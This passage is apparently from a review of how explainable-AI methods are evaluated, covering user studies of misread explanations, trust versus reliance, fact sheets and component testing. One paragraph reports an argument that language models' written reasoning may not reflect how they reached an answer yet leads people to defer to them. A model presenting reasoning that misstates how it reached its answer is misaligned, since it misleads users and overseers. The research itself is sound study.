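Tests in 2026 led to changes in the proposal. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. A neural network had given an applicant, "Alex", a score of 31 for a higher card limit. Participants saw a chart of each feature's contribution, a counterfactual and a set of individual conditional expectation curves, which plot the score as one feature changes. They had to say which features mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, which way the score would move if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

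People generally found the answer when an explanation contained it, but when it didn't, they rarely noticed, and they worked out an answer anyway. All nine participants ranked the features by the size or shape of the curves. But a steep curve only shows that the score would respond strongly to a change, not how much the current value contributed to the score. Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and four used the contribution chart to predict what would happen if a feature increased.

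Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, a term borrowed from software development. An explanation is leaky when it hides how the method works, but people need those details to tell what they may infer from the explanation.

The interviewers next showed all three explanations side by side. These included a counterfactual and a feature chart, the same pair as in the 2025 heart example, but seeing them together did not reliably correct people's mistakes. Participants tended to stick with the explanation they liked best, treating the others as confirmation when those seemed to agree with it and ignoring them when they didn't. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better. After reading about feature importance, one participant still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. Nine interviews are too few to show how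 common this is, but they are evidence against the simple version of the 2025 idea.

Xuan and colleagues therefore redesigned the chatbot to check whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If not, the chatbot says why and provides one that can. They tested this online with 316 people, each of whom saw either contribution charts or curves. One group saw only the explanation with a brief note, another used a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits, and a third used the full version. Both chatbot groups practised on two applicants and had to ask at least five questions about each.

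Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was that the explanation didn't contain the information needed to answer. The table shows how often people recognised this.

| What people received | Contribution chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
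| Chatbot that stated the limits and added a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who saw only the contribution chart got 67.6% of the answerable questions right, so most of their trouble was with what the chart left out. Scores on the answerable questions also rose with the chatbots, to 80.4% with the full version, so the chatbots did not simply teach people to choose "cannot tell". Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly between the groups, so a designer who relied only on those ratings would have missed the improvement.

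The design leaves some doubt about how far the result extends. Xuan and colleagues gave the chatbot a list of misreadings from the interviews, then tested people on much the same ones. The chatbot groups also spent five or six minutes longer on the study. No online group received a second explanation without a statement of limits, so the evidence against that approach comes only from the interviews. Even with the full version, people missed more than a third of the gaps.

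These gaps seem to come up often. By a language model's rough count, 77.5% of users' questions in the chat logs could not be answered from the explanation on the screen.

### Do people trust the model too much?

Small and colleagues said they wanted to learn whether explanations produce warranted or unwarranted trust, but the later experiments did not measure this. The 200-person study measured comprehension and confidence, and the 2026 study measured comprehension and people's ratings of the explanations and the chatbot. Overconfidence in a misreading is a warning sign of unwarranted trust, but someone can be sure what a chart means and still distrust the bank. A misreading can also make a model look worse than it is.

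These studies did not measure reliance either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes *trust*, which is an attitude, from *reliance*, which is a choice about how to act, and says people can have one without the other. To show unwarranted reliance, an experiment has to let people accept or reject a model's advice, include some wrong advice, and compare what people do with and without an explanation. Sokol's co-authored studies show that people misread accurate explanations, but not that this makes them follow bad advice.

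Other researchers have more direct evidence. In a study that *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) uses as its main case, people watched videos of three robots fetching food supplies across a field of boulders and lava. One robot justified its actions in plain language, one described them without justification and one displayed only unlabelled numbers. The numbers raised people's trust in the robot and their opinion of its intelligence, among people with and without a background in AI. Some of those without one thought the robot was clever because they couldn't understand it. There was nothing in the numbers to misread, so this comes close to trusting a model merely because it came with an explanation. But the participants only watched and gave their opinions, and never had to depend on a robot.

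*Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites a controlled study in which explanations made people rely more on AI without improving their joint decisions. The effect varies with the task and the user. For example, the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment overruled more wrong predictions when they could see the explanations.

Language models now often show written reasoning alongside an answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026), Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue that this reasoning makes a model seem to think and can lead people to defer to it, even when the text does not reflect how the model reached its answer. The paper includes no study with participants, but it cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. In those experiments, lay people who saw AI explanations, some of them written by language models, became more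 inclined to defer to the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

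## How should an explainer be specified and tested?

There are many standard measures of how well a model predicts, but researchers have not agreed on any for explanations. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, warned that this lack of agreement was leaving the limitations of explainers undiscovered or undisclosed. Sokol and Vogt (2024) made much the same complaint in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* In a review summarized in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), Timo Speith found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, including synonyms and overlapping terms.

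### Explainability Fact Sheets

In 2020, Sokol and Flach proposed a form for describing an explainer, with 36 items under five headings. Someone who knows the explainer well fills it in, and people choosing between explainers can compare the answers. Developers can also use the form as a checklist while they work.

The worked example is a sheet for LIME. The table paraphrases one item from each heading.

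| Heading | Items | Example | Answer for LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 9 | Which models can it explain? | Any, though a classifier must output probabilities |
| Operational | 10 | Can users read the explanation as causal? | No, and it gives no direct guide to action either |
| Usability | 11 | How closely does the explanation match the model? | Measure the error near the case, near the closest decision boundary and across the whole data set |
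| Safety | 4 | Does the same input always get the same explanation? | Not necessarily, because LIME relies on random samples |
| Validation | 2 | Has anyone tested it with people? | Yes, in three studies in the original LIME paper |

The usability answer lists three measurements but gives no results for them. This is reasonable because the error depends on the model and the data, but a bank or hospital still has to do the measuring.

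Other entries are useful because they record what LIME lacks. It does not account for the order of events, what the explainee already believes or whether the explanation tells them anything new. It also does not account for the model's confidence, although Sokol and Flach expect poor predictions to produce uninformative explanations. Under "caveats", they warn that the official software sorts numbers into ranges before it samples, so the samples spread over much more of the data than the word "local" in LIME's name suggests.

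A form like this can also mislead. The sheet's entry on stability states that nobody had studied the consistency of LIME's explanations, but the paper itself cites three studies, one co-written by Sokol and Flach, as finding LIME unstable and not local enough. The form defines consistency and stability separately, so the statement may be narrower than it looks. Someone who read only the sheet could still conclude that nobody had looked into the problem.

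Sokol and Flach chose self-reporting because they had no power to enforce a standard and feared that presenting the form as one would put people off and slow down research. People could fill in as much or as little as they liked. But developers can skip the items on which their explainer does badly, and nobody has to check the answers they do give. As a partial remedy, Sokol and Flach planned a public online repository where other people could add to the sheets and correct them, perhaps with peer review.

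The form does not seem to have become a common standard. In 2024, Sokol and Vogt described it as a list of desirable properties without a way to measure them. At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, researchers tried to design reusable XAI experiments. Although Sokol and Flach both took part, the resulting report by Stumpf and colleagues starts from another group's taxonomy and doesn't cite the fact sheets.

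### What is wrong with existing tests

Researchers often sort tests of explainers by a scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. *Functionally grounded* tests involve no people. For example, a program might remove the features that an explanation marks as important and measure how much the prediction changes. *Human-grounded* tests give people a simplified task, and *application-grounded* tests use the real task and the people who would do it.

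Sokol and Vogt reviewed all three types and found five problems:

- Results conflict. Explanations help people in some studies, make no difference in others and sometimes make people worse at the task.
- Researchers neglect context, even though a result from one audience and task often doesn't hold for another.
- Most tests treat an explanation as a single delivery. People usually explain things by going back and forth, and there are hardly any methods for evaluating that process.
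- Researchers test the explainer as one block, so when it fails, they can't tell which part was at fault.
- They rarely consider the quality of the model. If a model has learnt something false about the world, a perfectly accurate explanation of it will contain the same falsehood.

Researchers who run user studies often reuse doubtful protocols or invent new ones, which makes their results hard to compare. In 2020, Sokol and Flach warned against making participants choose the best of several explanations without letting them reject all of them. They also pointed out that everyone on a crowdsourcing site can use a computer, and that people may overlook the difference between two images unless someone highlights it.

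Some researchers have suggested replacing human participants with language models to save money. Sokol and Vogt doubt that this will produce meaningful results, because each setting is too specific.

### Correct explanations and effective ones

Sokol and Vogt propose dividing an explainer into parts before testing it. An algorithm extracts an *explanatory insight* from the model, such as the change that would reverse a prediction. An *explanatory artefact*, such as a sentence or chart, presents the insight to a person. A communication protocol determines how the person receives it and whether they can ask for more. Engineers can test the insight with algorithmic measures, without participants. The artefact and the communication need tests with users, in the setting where they will rely on them.

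An explanation is *correct* if it is true of the model and *effective* if its delivery works for the recipient, and it can be one without the other. A correct but ineffective explanation is wasted effort, while an effective but incorrect one is dangerous because people readily accept something false. Such an explanation could still get the highest score in a study that measured only satisfaction or trust.

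"Effective" can mean that an explanation convinces people or that it gives them a true understanding of the model. A false explanation can be very convincing, but it can't provide that understanding. Anyone who tests for effectiveness therefore has to say which they are measuring.

Sometimes a doctor will think a correct explanation is wrong, either because the model relies on a coincidence in its training data or because the doctor is mistaken about the illness. Sokol and Vogt say their framework makes these cases easy to tell apart, but a test of correctness only rules out an error in the explainer. Medical evidence is needed to determine whether the model or the doctor is wrong.

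### Testing an explainer in a hospital

Sokol and Vogt compare their approach with software testing. Engineers test each component alone (unit tests), then several together (integration tests), then the whole program (system tests), and finally whether it meets its users' needs (acceptance tests). The paper doesn't work through an example, but suppose an intensive-care unit has one free bed and a model that ranks patients by urgency. The explainer tells a nurse what would have had to differ for patient B to rank above patient A.

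A program can unit test the search by feeding each suggested change back into the model, checking that B overtakes A, and rejecting any suggestion with a physically impossible reading. The sentence on the screen needs its own unit test, in which nurses read sample sentences and say what they would conclude from them.

An integration test can find faults that appear only when the parts work together. Say that patient B would overtake patient A with a blood lactate reading of 2.54 or more, but the screen rounds this to 2.5. The search result is correct and the sentence is clear, but the nurse reads a false statement, because at 2.5 B would still rank below A. For the system test, the hospital would run everything from the patient records to the bedside screen, including cases with late laboratory results and missing readings.

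Stumpf and colleagues outline a study that could serve as the acceptance test. Nurses first choose a patient for the bed unaided, then see the model's ranking and can change their minds. One group sees only the ranking, another also sees counterfactuals, and a third sees how much each reading contributed to putting A above B. The model is right in 80% of cases, so researchers can count how often nurses follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. This would measure reliance directly, unlike the user studies Sokol co-authored. The study is only a design so far.

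Santos-Rodriguez, Sokol and colleagues organised a second Dagstuhl seminar on the difficulties of moving medical AI from the laboratory into clinical practice, and report on it in *From Research to Certification with Data-Driven Medical Decision Support Systems*.

### Do new counterfactual methods need user studies?

Testing components separately could spare researchers some expensive user studies. Sokol and Vogt argue that the inventor of a new algorithm for finding counterfactuals only needs to check its output, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. But they also say in the same paper that user study results tend not to carry over from one setting to another. If that is right, earlier studies of counterfactuals provide little evidence about how nurses would read them in intensive care.

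The only source the paper cites for this thorough testing is Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research on explanation. Sokol and Flach had described the same review more cautiously in 2020, writing that it showed counterfactuals could "in theory" have most of the desired properties and warning that some could be lost in implementation. Research on how people explain things to one another is a good reason to try counterfactuals, but it doesn't test the sentences a particular program produces.

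There is also evidence that the details of an explanation matter. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Kuhl and colleagues of how users' behaviour depends on whether a counterfactual describes a better or a worse outcome. Most of the people Xuan and colleagues later interviewed misread the counterfactual they saw.

The exemption is easier to defend if it covers only research papers about algorithms. If a new algorithm finds the same kind of counterfactual faster, and the software displays it the same way, another user study would add little. A hospital that installs the software still has to find out how its own nurses interpret its explanations, as Sokol and Vogt's wider framework also requires.

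That framework doesn't give the hospital an exact workflow to follow. Sokol and Vogt say they don't prescribe one, and they leave templates and study designs for later. They also set no pass mark for correctness and no minimum number of participants.

### What researchers test in practice

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on XAI in a large database. Only 253 had phrases in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation by people, such as "user feedback". The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a test of their method with people.

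The true share is almost certainly higher. The search counted words like "user" and "human" only when a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview" came right after them. "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five papers evaluated their methods with users. They point out that even if their own figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested with people.

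In Sokol and Vogt's view, a paper about an algorithm doesn't need a user study if it claims only that the output is correct. The shortage of user studies is a problem for papers that claim people will understand the output. Some of the 128 studies were also weak evidence of understanding. Thirteen didn't say how many people took part, and several others relied on two or three experts. Many used students in place of the doctors or pilots who would use the system. Many also asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse one.

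Studies in medicine often have a different gap, because they don't measure whether the explanations are correct about the model. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies and found only one that did, while 31 measured trust. Studies of understanding usually asked participants to rate their own, and only two used questionnaires to find out how participants thought the system worked. The 82 studies had an average of 34.5 participants, and 21 of the 41 that were purely quantitative had 16 or fewer.

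Some teams may have checked correctness in separate technical papers, which the review would have left out. But where nobody checked it, we can't tell whether an explanation that doctors trust is useful or dangerous.

Stumpf and colleagues recommend making sure that an explanation is technically sound before testing it with users. This matches Sokol and Vogt's approach, but it is not independent support because Sokol was at the seminar.

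### How correct does an explanation have to be?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an explanation's correctness affects understanding. They showed 200 people a series of wavy lines and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each one. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew its rule exactly. Each line contained one short stretch with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), hidden among random bumps of similar size.

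A coloured band showed participants which part of the line had supposedly decided its classification. One group saw the band in the correct position. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was correctly placed. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the classification of 20 more without it, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

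| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, and nobody in the two lowest groups answered more than 75% of the questions correctly. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The researchers could rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more between 70% and 55%.

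This supports Sokol and Vogt's view that an explainer needs both kinds of test. People scored close to chance when the explanations were incorrect, but correct explanations did not guarantee success. Even in the 100% group, only 23 of 51 scored 80% or more, and many of the rest did little better than chance.

The results fit less well with the claim that extracting an insight and presenting it are "virtually independent" problems. Raising an explainer's correctness from 55% to 70% would be a large improvement on an algorithmic measure, but these participants gained almost nothing from it. Researchers would need to know how much error users can tolerate before setting a sensible pass mark for the algorithm.

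Participants' ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct explanations. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly almost not at all when they weren't. A hospital that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore be least likely to notice a problem when its explainer was wrong.

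Baer and colleagues tested only one kind of error, in one kind of explanation, on an artificial task. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the badly placed bands misled people or simply failed to help them. The researchers also chose a task in which prior knowledge was no use, and they note that in practice expertise could compensate for an incorrect explanation or worsen its effects.
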